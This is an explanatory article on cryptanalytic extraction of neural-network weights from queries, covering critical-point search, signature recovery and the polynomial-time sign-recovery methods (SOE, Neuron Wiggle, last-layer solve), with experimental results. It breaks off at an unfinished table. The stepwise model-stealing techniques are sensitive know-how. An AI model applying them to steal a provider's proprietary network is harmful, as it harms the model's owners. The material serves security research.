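# Polynomial-time cryptanalytic extraction of neural network weights

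## How queries reveal a network's weights, and why signs were the obstacle

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights and biases, whose values are chosen during training. Many companies let customers send inputs to a network and receive its outputs without revealing these values. Model extraction is the attempt to reconstruct the network from those inputs and outputs. Some extraction attacks aim only to produce a copy that does the same job about as well, while cryptanalytic extraction aims to recover the parameters themselves. Its methods come from the analysis of ciphers, where an attacker feeds chosen messages to an encryption device and works out the secret key from the results.

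Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) drew that comparison explicitly in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and built an attack on it. The attack recovers a network one layer at a time, much as a cryptanalyst strips the rounds off a block cipher. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but for most network shapes the computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, because the attack has no efficient way to find the last missing bit for each neuron, its plus or minus sign. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) removed this exponential step and kept most of the rest of the attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, which appeared at Eurocrypt 2024.

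### What the attacker sees and wants

Both attacks apply to fully connected networks with the ReLU activation function. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers, where layer i takes a vector v and computes A⁽ⁱ⁾v + b⁽ⁱ⁾. The matrix A⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights and the vector b⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the biases, with one row of the matrix and one bias for each neuron. Each hidden layer then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every neuron's value, which replaces negative values with zero. The final layer omits this step. A neuron is active at a given input if its value before the ReLU is positive, and inactive if it is negative. A string such as 784-128-1 describes a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and one output.

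ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The attack gets all its information from the points where a neuron switches.

The attacker knows the network's architecture (the number of layers and their widths) and can submit any vector of real numbers. The network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and returns its raw output, before any rounding or reduction to a class name. Carlini and colleagues considered only the piecewise linear activation fundamental and expected later work to relax the other conditions. These conditions favor the attacker, and an image service that accepts only ordinary pixel values and returns a label would not meet the ones on inputs and outputs.

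Even under these conditions, no number of queries can determine the weights completely, since different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Canales-Martínez and colleagues add some degenerate cases, such as two identical neurons that could be merged.

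Whether reordering and rescaling are otherwise the only symmetries depends on the weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings that the function determines up to these two operations. They also constructed regions where further redundancy remains even though no neuron is superfluous. Carlini and colleagues had already suspected something similar. They could not match the weights of some extracted networks to the target's, even though the networks' outputs agreed to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on all but a billionth of inputs.

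The sensible goal is therefore functionally equivalent extraction, which means finding any set of weights that computes the same function. Because computers round numbers, Carlini and colleagues require the copy's output to be within ε of the original's on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

### From a kink to a neuron's weights

Plotting the network's output along a straight line through the space of inputs gives a graph made of straight segments. The graph bends where some neuron's value passes through zero. An input at which exactly one neuron has the value zero is called a critical point, and the attack begins by collecting many of them.

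A network with two inputs and a single neuron is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2)

The attacker knows none of these numbers. Suppose the search runs along the line from (0, 1) to (3, 1). At (0, 1) the output is 0 and the graph is flat. At (3, 1) the output is 12 and rises by 6 per unit of x₁. The two straight lines, extended towards each other, meet at (1, 1), at height 0. The attacker queries (1, 1), gets 0 as predicted, and concludes that the graph has a single bend there. A different value would have meant more than one bend, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried each half. Plain bisection would also find the bend, but it would need one query for every bit of precision. Several bends can match the prediction by accident, but Carlini and colleagues found this to be rare.

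At the critical point x the attacker picks a direction D and a small step ε, and computes a second difference:

(f(x + εD) + f(x − εD) − 2f(x)) / ε

On a straight stretch this is zero, whatever the slope. At a critical point everything straight cancels too, and only the contribution of the one switching neuron is left. Let A be that neuron's weights. Let Γ be the matrix by which the earlier layers, near x, turn a small change of the network's input into a change of the values entering the neuron's layer. A step of εD moves the neuron's value from zero to εA·(ΓD), and the opposite step moves it to −εA·(ΓD). The ReLU lets through whichever of the two is positive. What gets through reaches the output multiplied by some factor c, the neuron's output coefficient, which depends on the later layers. So

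second difference along D = c·|A·(ΓD)|

Carlini and colleagues built their practical attack on this relation, and *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) gives a clean proof of it. The attacker does not know c, but c is the same for every direction at a given critical point, so it cancels in ratios.

In the first layer Γ changes nothing, because the network's input is the layer's input, and the attacker can vary one coordinate at a time. Write e₁ and e₂ for unit steps in x₁ and x₂. In the example the second differences at (1, 1) are

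- along e₁: 3·|2| = 6
- along e₂: 3·|−4| = 12
- along e₁ + e₂: 3·|2 − 4| = 6

The ratio of 6 to 12 means that the second weight is twice as large as the first in magnitude. If the weights had the same sign, the combined direction would have given 18. It gave 6, so the signs are opposite. The attacker now has the neuron's signature, (1, −2), which is its weights up to an unknown common factor. The neuron's value at (1, 1) is zero, so on the same scale 1·1 − 2·1 + b = 0, and b = 1. The true weights are (2, −4) and the true bias is 2, exactly twice the recovered values.

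Canales-Martínez and colleagues leave out the absolute value in the identity when they summarise this step as a ratio of slope differences. Applied to the example, their formula gives +2 for the ratio of the weights, but the correct value is −2. Carlini and colleagues' idealised version avoids the absolute value by measuring all the slopes at the same two points on either side of the bend. This requires two step sizes, one much smaller than the other, and very small steps lose accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. Their working version therefore steps and measures along the same direction, then determines the relative signs with the addition test.

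### Several layers

In a deeper network the search along lines returns critical points of neurons in every layer, mixed together and without labels. Carlini and colleagues separate them by repetition. They run the first-layer procedure at every critical point. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature. For a neuron further in, the procedure measures a mixture of weights that depends on which neurons in between happen to be active, and this usually changes from one point to the next. Signatures that recur belong to the first layer, and the attacker sets the others aside. Enough critical points make recurrence nearly certain: if all N neurons turn up equally often, a sample well above N log N contains at least two for each. (In deep networks the rule can fail, as Liu and colleagues later showed.)

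From the second layer on, the attacker can no longer change one coordinate of the layer's input at a time, because they directly control only the network's input, and the earlier layers mix and partly block changes to it. But the attacker has already recovered those layers and can compute Γ. The attacker takes many random directions D, computes ΓD for each, measures the second differences, and fixes the relative signs with the addition test. Each direction then gives one linear equation in the neuron's unknown weights, and the attacker solves the system with linear algebra.

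The solution has gaps because, at any one input, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are typically inactive. They output zero even when the input changes slightly, so the weights attached to them have no effect and the attacker cannot measure them there. The attacker therefore recovers only a partial signature. Another critical point of the same neuron, in a region where other neurons are active, fills in other entries. Suppose one point gives (2, −4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (−1, 2, ?, ?, 5). On the two entries they share, the second is −½ times the first, so rescaling the first and merging them gives (−1, 2, ?, −3, 5). As this example shows, the factor between two such observations can be negative. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in their definition in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*.

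The same comparison shows whether two critical points belong to one neuron, since unrelated neurons will almost never have proportional entries. Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures when enough of their normalised entries agree to within about 10⁻⁵, and treat each linked group as a neuron. The attacker then keeps as many of the largest groups as the layer has neurons, which requires knowing the layer's width, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. To recover entries that are still missing, the attacker moves from a known critical point along the surface on which the neuron's value stays zero. The surface bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, and past each bend a different set of weights becomes measurable.

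Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. The first layer comes out accurate to about one part in a million, but Carlini and colleagues saw the error grow to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to ruin the third. To fix this, they used the rough copy to predict further critical points of a neuron, searched the real network for the true critical point near each prediction, and solved for the weights again from the corrected points. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

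Once the attacker has fully recovered a layer, they can compute its output for any input, and the next layer becomes the first unknown one. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off the layer. The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving a system of linear equations.

### The bit that second differences cannot see

To fully recover a layer, the attacker must know on which side of its boundary each neuron is active, and the signature does not contain this. In the example, (1, −2) with bias 1 and (−1, 2) with bias −1 describe the same boundary, but at the point (3, 1), 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) equals 12 and 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) equals 0. Rescaling cannot correct a wrong sign. *Normal Alignment* (2026), a later paper on sign recovery, explains that the outgoing weights can compensate for a positive factor, but a negative factor swaps the neuron's active and inactive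 sides.

More second differences would not help, for a simple algebraic reason. For every number z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Near a critical point, flipping a neuron's sign changes the output by c times z, where z is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Second differences cancel such terms, so the two versions bend by the same amount at the same place and differ only in slope. In a network with a single neuron, the slope would reveal the sign, since the output is flat on the inactive side. In a larger network, many other neurons also contribute to the slope on both sides, and the attacker does not yet know how much they contribute.

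Carlini and colleagues had a good test, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues named Freeze, for cases where the attacker can hold the other neurons in the layer still. The attacker starts at a critical point of the target neuron and queries two nearby inputs, one that slightly raises the neuron's recovered value and one that slightly lowers it, both leaving every other neuron in the layer unchanged. On the inactive side, the ReLU blocks the change and the output stays the same. In the example, where the recovered signature is (1, −2), a step from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) raises the recovered value and takes the output from 0 to 3. A step to (0.5, 1) lowers the value and leaves the output at 0, so the recovered sign is correct. If the output had instead stayed the same when the recovered value rose, the attacker would have flipped the neuron's sign.

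Freeze takes some linear algebra and two queries per neuron beyond the one at the critical point, but it has to keep the other neurons' values fixed. In a layer of n neurons, the required change has to satisfy n equations, one for each neuron, so the attacker needs about n independent ways of moving the layer's input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call the set of small changes an attacker can make to that input the space of control. For the first hidden layer, this is the entire input space, and Freeze works as long as the layer is no wider than the input. In deeper layers, inactive neurons remove directions, about half of them at the first ReLU step, so each layer has to be roughly half as wide as the one before for the equations to stay solvable. Few useful networks have that shape. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that almost all interesting networks are expansive, meaning that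 some hidden layer is wider than the input.

For those networks they fell back on trying every combination of signs. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, and they needed a way to recognise the right one without extracting the next layer for each guess. They collected inputs that are all critical points of the same neuron in the next layer, by following that neuron's surface as it bends. These inputs must be varied enough that every neuron in the current layer is positive at some of them and negative at others. Under the correct pattern, the attacker can compute the current layer's outputs at all these inputs, and a single set of weights and one bias must make the next neuron's value zero at every one of them. Under a wrong pattern, such weights and bias almost certainly do not exist. The last hidden layer is easier to test, since the attacker can check directly whether a linear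 final layer reproduces the observed outputs.

The attacker can reuse the same queries for every guess, so the number of queries stays modest, but the computing time doubles with each added neuron. Twenty neurons have about a million possible sign patterns, few enough to test them all.

What this allowed in 2020 was still well beyond earlier functionally equivalent extraction, which had stopped at one or two hidden layers. These are the largest and deepest networks that Carlini and colleagues reported, together with their largest expansive one:

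| Network | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 2 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 3 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 2 | 620 | about 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The network with 100,480 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits, took under an hour to extract. Extraction was feasible at that size because the network has a single hidden layer, much narrower than the input, which is the ideal case for Freeze. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that finding its signs that way takes about 2³⁵ operations, against 2¹²⁸ for a search through all the patterns. The expansive network in the table has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer. With 256 neurons in a layer, still a modest width, the search would have to cover 2²⁵⁶ patterns, a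 78-digit number.

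## Three ways to recover the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replace the search through sign patterns with three methods, each suited to different layers. All three assume that the attacker already knows every earlier layer and the current layer's signatures, and lacks only the signs. The choice of method depends mainly on how freely the attacker can still change the values entering the layer.

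### How much control survives the earlier layers

The dimension of the space of control at a given layer is the rank of Γ, the matrix that carries small input changes through the earlier layers. Inactive neurons in those layers remove directions that later layers cannot restore. The rank is therefore at most the smallest number of active neurons in any earlier layer, a bound that Liu and colleagues state explicitly.

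If about half the neurons in each layer are inactive, one might expect control to halve at every step. Eight layers of 256 neurons would then leave the attacker a single direction. Canales-Martínez and colleagues checked this on a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These are their averages over 10,000 random inputs:

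| Hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 127 | 80 | 72 | 74 | 82 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Rank after the layer | 127 | 80 | 71 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

The rank drops sharply at first and then stays at 68. To see why, take a layer of two neurons and suppose that the attacker can move its input only along a line. The layer's weights turn that line to some new angle. If one of the two neurons is inactive, the ReLU flattens the line onto the other neuron's axis, and a slanted line flattened onto an axis is still a line. The attacker would lose it only if it happened to point exactly along the inactive neuron's axis. In the same way, a 68-dimensional space at a generic angle survives any layer with at least 68 active neurons, and the later layers of this network have more than that. (The rank settles a little below 72, the lowest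 average in the first row, presumably because the layer with the fewest active neurons differs from input to input.)

In the deeper layers, then, the attacker has to find 256 signs with about 68 directions of movement.

### Solving for all the signs at once

Where the attacker has enough directions, ordinary linear algebra is sufficient. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this method SOE, for system of equations. The attacker picks an input x, which need not be a critical point, and changes it by an amount Δₖ small enough that no neuron switches. The output then changes by

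f(x + Δₖ) − f(x) = G·I·A·Γ·Δₖ

On the right, Γ turns the input change into a change of the values entering the layer, and the layer's weights A turn that into changes of its neurons' values. The diagonal matrix I has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so it deletes the changes that the ReLU blocks. G carries the rest through the later layers to the output. The attacker can compute AΓΔₖ, up to a factor for each neuron, but knows neither I nor G. Writing yₖ for AΓΔₖ, c for the unknown product GI, and zₖ for the observed change in the output gives

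c · yₖ = zₖ

Each direction Δₖ supplies one such equation, and the entries of c are the unknowns. Entry j of c is neuron j's output coefficient if the neuron is active at x, and zero otherwise, because the matrix I removes inactive neurons.

With two neurons, suppose that one input change produces y₁ = (1, 0) and another produces y₂ = (0, 1), and that the output changes by 5 and 0. Then c = (5, 0), so neuron 1 is active at x and neuron 2 is inactive. The attacker computes each neuron's value at x from the recovered weights. An inactive neuron's true value is negative, so if the recovered value of neuron 2 is positive, its sign is wrong and the attacker flips it. Neuron 1 is active, so the attacker flips its sign if its recovered value is negative. Each input change doesn't have to affect only one neuron. For example, y₁ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (1, −1) with output changes of 5 and 5 give the same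 c.

The unknown factor in each signature is harmless because it doesn't change which entries of the solution are zero. If the recovered weights of neuron j are −2 times the true ones, the jth entry of every yₖ is also scaled by −2, and the jth entry of the solution is divided by −2. Rounding causes more trouble, because entries that should be zero come out small instead. Canales-Martínez and colleagues count entries below a threshold as zero, and they expect zero and nonzero entries to be harder to tell apart in much deeper networks.

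SOE resembles Freeze, but it solves for the output coefficients and needs only one system for the whole layer. Freeze needs a new system for every neuron, because it solves for an input direction that changes only that neuron's value.

Both methods need the same amount of control. A layer of n neurons has n unknown coefficients, and the attacker can obtain only as many independent equations as the space of control has dimensions. At a typical input, the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network would yield about 127 equations for 256 unknowns. But if the first layer is no wider than the network's input, the attacker can usually choose positive values for all its neurons and solve for an input that produces them. All the first-layer neurons are then active, which gives the attacker full control over what enters the second layer. Liu and colleagues describe SOE as usually applicable only to the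 first layer, which is too pessimistic for an attacker who may submit any input. From the third layer on, the attacker generally cannot do this, and SOE, like Freeze, needs layers that keep roughly halving in width.

### Wiggling one neuron at a time

SOE fails abruptly when there are too few equations. The Neuron Wiggle, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues present as their main result, only becomes less reliable. It determines the sign of one neuron at a time by a vote.

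The attacker starts at a critical point x* of the target neuron j and looks for a wiggle δ that changes this neuron's value a lot and the other neurons' values only a little. A wiggle changes the value of neuron k by eₖ = Aₖ·δ, where Aₖ is that neuron's row of weights. Among wiggles of a given length, one parallel to Aⱼ changes neuron j's value the most, and the attacker knows this direction up to sign from the signature. The unknown sign does not matter yet, because the attacker will try both δ and −δ, which change the neuron's value by equal amounts in opposite directions.

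In a deep layer, the ideal wiggle usually lies outside the space of control. The attacker therefore projects the signature onto that space to get the closest direction they can produce, and scales the result down to a small vector δ. They then solve ΓΔ = δ for an input change Δ and query the network at x*, x* + Δ and x* − Δ.

The target neuron is active on only one side of x*. Let S, the signal, be its contribution to the output change on that side, and let N, the noise, be the combined contribution of the layer's other active neurons there. The output changes by S + N on the active side and by −N on the other side, where the ReLU blocks the target neuron and the other contributions reverse. The attacker assumes that the side with the larger change in absolute size is the active one. If the neuron's recovered value rises on that side, the attacker keeps the recovered sign, and otherwise flips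 it.

With a signal of 3, the outcome depends on the noise as follows:

| Noise | Change on the active side | Change on the inactive side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 1 | right |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | right |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | wrong |

The attacker errs only when the noise is in the opposite direction to the signal and more than half the signal's size, so noise in the same direction never causes an error, however large.

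This asymmetry makes it worthwhile to vote across many critical points of the same neuron. The active neurons in the later layers usually differ from one critical point to another, so the output coefficients differ, and so do the signal and noise. If the noise agrees with the signal half the time and opposes it otherwise, the attacker is right whenever they agree and sometimes when they don't, so each critical point gives the right answer more often than not. Canales-Martínez and colleagues take a majority vote over about 200 critical points per neuron. They call the majority's share of the votes the confidence level and re-examine neurons for which it is low. If the network has several outputs, the attacker compares the lengths of the two vectors of output changes. This makes errors rarer because the coefficients of all the outputs are unlikely to be unfavorable at once.

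Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate the signal's strength for a layer whose weight rows are random unit vectors in n dimensions. With full control, a wiggle of length 1 along the target's row changes the target's value by 1. Two random directions in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other neurons' values each change by only about 1/√n. If half the neurons are active, the changes that pass the ReLU form a vector of length about √1.5 ≈ 1.22 on the target's active side and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 on its inactive side. They expect a ratio of this size to persist through the later layers.

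With only d directions of control, the signal falls to about √(d/n), the typical length of a random unit vector after projection onto a d-dimensional space, while the noise stays about the same. For d = 68 and n = 256, the signal is about 0.52 and the two lengths become 0.88 and 0.71, a much smaller gap but one that a vote can still detect. If the noise is symmetric and bell-shaped and all output coefficients have the same size, a single comparison on one output is right about 64% of the time, and a majority vote over 200 independent comparisons gives the wrong sign for fewer than one neuron in ten thousand. Under the same assumptions, the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to n/d. This estimate is heuristic, and the method's polynomial running time depends on something like it being true.

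When a hidden layer is much wider than the network's input, or than the narrowest layer before it, d/n is small, which suggests a faint signal. Very narrow layers have a different problem, which is that a wiggle aimed at one neuron also moves other neurons in the layer. This happens because random directions in few dimensions are not close to perpendicular. Their typical overlap is 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 256 dimensions and 0.35 for eight.

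The assumption of symmetric noise can also fail for individual neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that testing more critical points would fix the wrong signs they found. This would work if the noise varied independently from point to point, but Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that extra points did not help for many neurons. The confidence level settled after about ten points, and using more than 15 recovered few additional signs. They traced the difficulty to neurons whose weights are close to those of others in the same layer. To test this, they altered the weights of two such neurons from a network trained on handwritten digits. The vote gave the wrong sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron closer to its neighbors, and the right sign with high confidence when they moved it away. If the neighbors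 consistently cancel the target's contribution, more votes only increase confidence in the wrong sign.

### The last hidden layer

The output layer has no ReLU, so a neuron in the last hidden layer has the same output coefficient at every input. If that coefficient is small, the wiggle gives a weak signal at every critical point, and the attacker can no longer get a stronger one by trying others. But the constant coefficients let the attacker combine measurements from anywhere in the input space into one system of equations.

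The attacker first measures the coefficients. At a critical point of neuron k, the attacker takes the second difference and divides it by the size of the change in the neuron's value, which can be computed from the recovered weights. This gives cₖ regardless of the neuron's sign. The same measurement is possible in any layer, but in earlier layers the result holds only near that critical point.

Next, the attacker queries random inputs x and computes each neuron's recovered value eₖ, including its bias. Let sₖ be 1 if the recovered sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. The neuron's true output is ReLU(eₖ) in the first case and ReLU(−eₖ) in the second, so

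f(x) = Σₖ cₖ·[sₖ·ReLU(eₖ) + (1 − sₖ)·ReLU(−eₖ)] + b

where b is the bias of the output layer. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this simplifies to

f(x) − Σₖ cₖ·ReLU(−eₖ) = Σₖ cₖ·eₖ·sₖ + b

The attacker knows everything on the left and every product cₖ·eₖ on the right. The unknowns are b and the n values sₖ, so n + 1 suitable inputs determine them all.

Take two neurons with coefficients 2 and 3, and suppose that the attacker queries three inputs:

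| Recovered values | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2s₁ + 3s₂ + b = 3 |
| (1, −1) | 6 | 2s₁ − 3s₂ + b = 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −2s₁ + 3s₂ + b = −1 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s₂ = 0, and subtracting the third from the first gives s₁ = 1. The bias is then 1. The first neuron's sign was right, but the second's was wrong, so the attacker flips it.

Like SOE, this method solves a linear system for a whole layer, but the narrow space of control does not limit it. SOE has to collect its equations around a single input, because in earlier layers the coefficients change when a neuron in a later layer switches. With this method, the attacker can use inputs from many regions, and each region adds directions that the others lack.

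### What each method costs, and where it applies

For the CIFAR-10 network, Canales-Martínez and colleagues assign SOE to the first two hidden layers, the wiggle to layers three to seven, and the third method to layer eight. In the table, n is the number of neurons in the layer, d₀ is the number of inputs, m is the larger of the two, and s is the number of critical points per neuron. The running times omit constant factors.

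| Method | Layers | Queries per layer | Queries for n = 256 | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOE | 1–2 | n + 1 | 257 | n³ |
| Neuron Wiggle | 3–7 | 3sn | 153,600 (s = 200) | s·n·m³ |
| Last hidden layer | 8 | 4n + 1 | 1,025 | n·m³ |

The wiggle's formula gives about 10¹⁵ operations for one layer of this network, which is an ordinary amount for a large computer and far fewer than a search through 2²⁵⁶ sign patterns would take. The attacker can also split the work, since each neuron's vote is independent of the others. Shen and colleagues note that the wiggle uses only the target neuron's signature, so it is not affected by an error elsewhere in the layer or a wrong guess about the layer's width.

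The first version of the paper gives the wiggle's running time as s·n³ both for one neuron and for a whole layer, which cannot both be right. Its equation for the last hidden layer also has s₁ in one place where sₖ belongs. The revised version corrects both errors but still describes the sign as +1 or −1, although the equation works only with 1 and 0.

The query counts exclude the search for critical points. SOE needs none and the last-layer method needs one per neuron, but the wiggle needs about 200, which take many queries to find if the neuron rarely switches. The counts also exclude the checks that finite precision makes necessary. A wiggle has to be small enough that no other neuron switches, but large enough to distinguish its effect from rounding errors. In Foerster and colleagues' implementation, a correct wiggle typically changed the output by about 10⁻⁹, with rounding errors near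 10⁻¹⁵, and each vote took five queries instead of three.

The choice of method for each layer changes if the network widens after its input. With 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, SOE has too few equations even for the first layer, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues used the wiggle for the first two layers and the last-layer method for the third. The hardest case is a middle layer whose neurons are few or close together and whose space of control has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. SOE cannot solve such a layer, the last-layer method does not apply, and the wiggle may return a wrong sign for some neurons.

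## What the CIFAR-10 experiment showed, and how far complete extraction has got

How often the wiggle gives a wrong sign depends on the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues first tried their methods on artificial networks that fit their noise estimate, with random unit vectors as weights and biases that keep each neuron active half the time. They recovered all 600 signs in one with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons. Their main test was the trained CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. It has 1,249,802 weights and biases and classifies 52.5% of the test images correctly. That accuracy is normal for a fully connected ReLU network, though other designs had already reached 99.5%.

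### The signs of 2,048 neurons

The experiment covered only the signs and took the correct signature of every neuron as given. With the preferred method for each layer, the results were:

| Hidden layers | Method | Time | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | SOE | 16 seconds per layer | 0 of 512 |
| 3–7 | Neuron Wiggle | about 234 seconds per neuron | 3 of 1,280 |
| 8 | Last hidden layer | 189 seconds | 0 of 256 |

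The abstract's total time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer is a projection from the time per neuron. If each core handles one neuron, a layer takes about four minutes and eight layers take about 32 minutes. Using the faster methods where they apply would reduce this to 23 minutes. Processing one neuron at a time would take about three and a half days for the five wiggle layers alone.

The projected running time is also somewhat low, because it is based on the average neuron, and a layer is finished only when its slowest neuron is. In layer 7, the slowest neuron took 684 seconds. If the other layers are similar, a real run would take closer to an hour. Much of the time is spent finding critical points, which took about 110 seconds per neuron, compared with 10 in the artificial networks. This is partly because the trained network contains neurons that almost never switch between active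 and inactive.

For comparison, Canales-Martínez and colleagues also ran the wiggle on the three layers where they preferred other methods. Over all eight layers, it got 10 of 2,048 signs wrong, with one error in layer 1, two in layer 2, three in layer 7 and four in layer 8. All ten had low confidence levels. In layer 7, for example, the wiggle chose the wrong sign for one neuron by 105 votes to 95.

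### Running both steps together

Foerster and colleagues built a single program that recovers both signatures and signs, and tested it on networks trained on standard data. As the previous section described, using more critical points did not determine the signs of the hard neurons. Sign errors matter more than their low rate suggests, because the team found that a single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer. Three wrong signs in layer 7 would be enough to stop the attack on the CIFAR-10 network at layer 8.

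Wrong signs also make the copy itself less faithful to the original. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, flipping the sign of one hard neuron in the second layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original's predictions to 94.5%. Five flips reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 flips to 27%.

Foerster and colleagues use this fragility to test the signs of the doubtful neurons. They attack the next layer once for each combination of signs and keep the one for which the extraction finishes without errors. Ten doubtful neurons require 1,024 attempts, which can run in parallel. This is feasible, but it brings back the exponential search, though only over the doubtful neurons.

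They also found that sign recovery was no longer the slow step. For the second layer of a 784-64-64-1 network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, signature recovery took 4,650 seconds on average and sign recovery took seven. Signature recovery took 496 seconds for the same architecture trained from a different random start, and 135 seconds for one trained on random data, like the networks of the 2020 experiments. The attack's own random choices also affected its speed and accuracy. On the second layer of a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, three runs took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong, while a fourth took 54 seconds and made no mistakes.

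Depth was a bigger obstacle, as Foerster and colleagues found on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons (784-16⁽⁸⁾-1). They had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in layer 4 when they stopped after 36 hours, and a separate attempt on layer 8 recovered none in the same time. They attributed this to neurons that rarely become active, since the attacker needs critical points that together activate every neuron in the previous layer.

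### Why signatures went wrong in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues traced the failure, which more computing time would not have solved, to two faults in the 2020 method. Both faults get worse as networks get deeper.

The first problem is a shortage of equations. At a critical point, the attacker wants the weights that connect the target neuron to the active neurons of the previous layer. The number of independent equations is the rank of Γ, which can be smaller than the number of active neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, an average input activates 99 neurons in layer 7, but the rank there is only 68, so the attacker has 68 equations for 99 unknown weights. Many solutions fit, and the original method picks one that is usually wrong. Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they started from finished signatures.

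Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of solutions and intersect it with the set from another critical point of the same neuron. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2, 3), but the first critical point reveals only the first two, so its solutions are (1, 2, t) for any t. The second point reveals only the last two, on a different scale, so its solutions are (s, 4, 6) for any s. Halving the second set makes the middle entries agree, which gives s/2 = 1 and t = 3 and recovers the weights (1, 2, 3).

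The two sets in this small example would have met even if the points belonged to different neurons, because there are three equations and three unknowns (s, t and the scale). Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only when there are more equations than unknowns, which makes an accidental match very unlikely. In layer 4 of a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, the original method had given a unique solution for only about 6% of the critical points. With intersections, at least 90% of the target layer's critical points became usable.

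The second fault is in the rule that recurring signatures belong to the current layer, because a neuron several layers deeper can also produce them. If the neurons in between are in the same states at two of its critical points, the procedure measures the same mixture of weights both times, and the attacker mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the current layer.

To catch these, Liu and colleagues use the fact that a neuron's surface bends only where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. The attacker knows all the neurons before the current layer, so they can predict every bend in the surface of a neuron in that layer. If the surface bends anywhere else, the neuron lies deeper. A deeper neuron can still pass this test, since the attacker may have missed a bend, so Liu and colleagues also discard groups of matching points that are unusually small, have many gaps, or match too many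 points already known to be deeper.

False matches are mainly a problem in narrow networks, where few combinations of neuron states are possible. In layer 4 of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 groups of at least three matching points, and only three of those groups were false. Wide networks are hard because the attacker has to compare critical points in pairs, so the work grows at least with the square of the number of points.

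### Combining SOE with the wiggle

Liu and colleagues found a way to recover the signs without relying on the wiggle's unreliable votes or searching through combinations. SOE has too few equations in deep layers, but the attacker can reduce the number of unknowns. If they already trust the sign of a neuron that is inactive at the chosen input, they know that its output coefficient is zero. Suppose there are 100 independent equations for 256 neurons. The attacker needs an input at which at least 156 neurons are inactive. They accept the wiggle's signs for the 156 most confident of these, then solve for the other 100 neurons.

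An attacker can also get more equations from nearby regions where only neurons in earlier layers have changed state. The output coefficients are the same there, but Γ differs, which provides new directions. In some layers this gives enough equations that the wiggle isn't needed.

On the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the wiggle alone now got 15 signs wrong, using up to a million critical points instead of 200 per neuron. The combined method got none wrong in either of two versions. Liu and colleagues describe the results as highly confident, but in some layers the method still relied on votes with a confidence of only 0.56 or 0.62, below the average of 0.64 that Foerster and colleagues had found among wrong signs. The test also gave the attacker all the preceding layers, so it does not amount to extracting this network.

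### Extraction from queries alone

Liu and colleagues then attempted end-to-end extraction, in which the attacker has only the architecture and the answers to queries. They tried three much narrower networks with eight hidden layers each:

| Network | Training data | Effective weights recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
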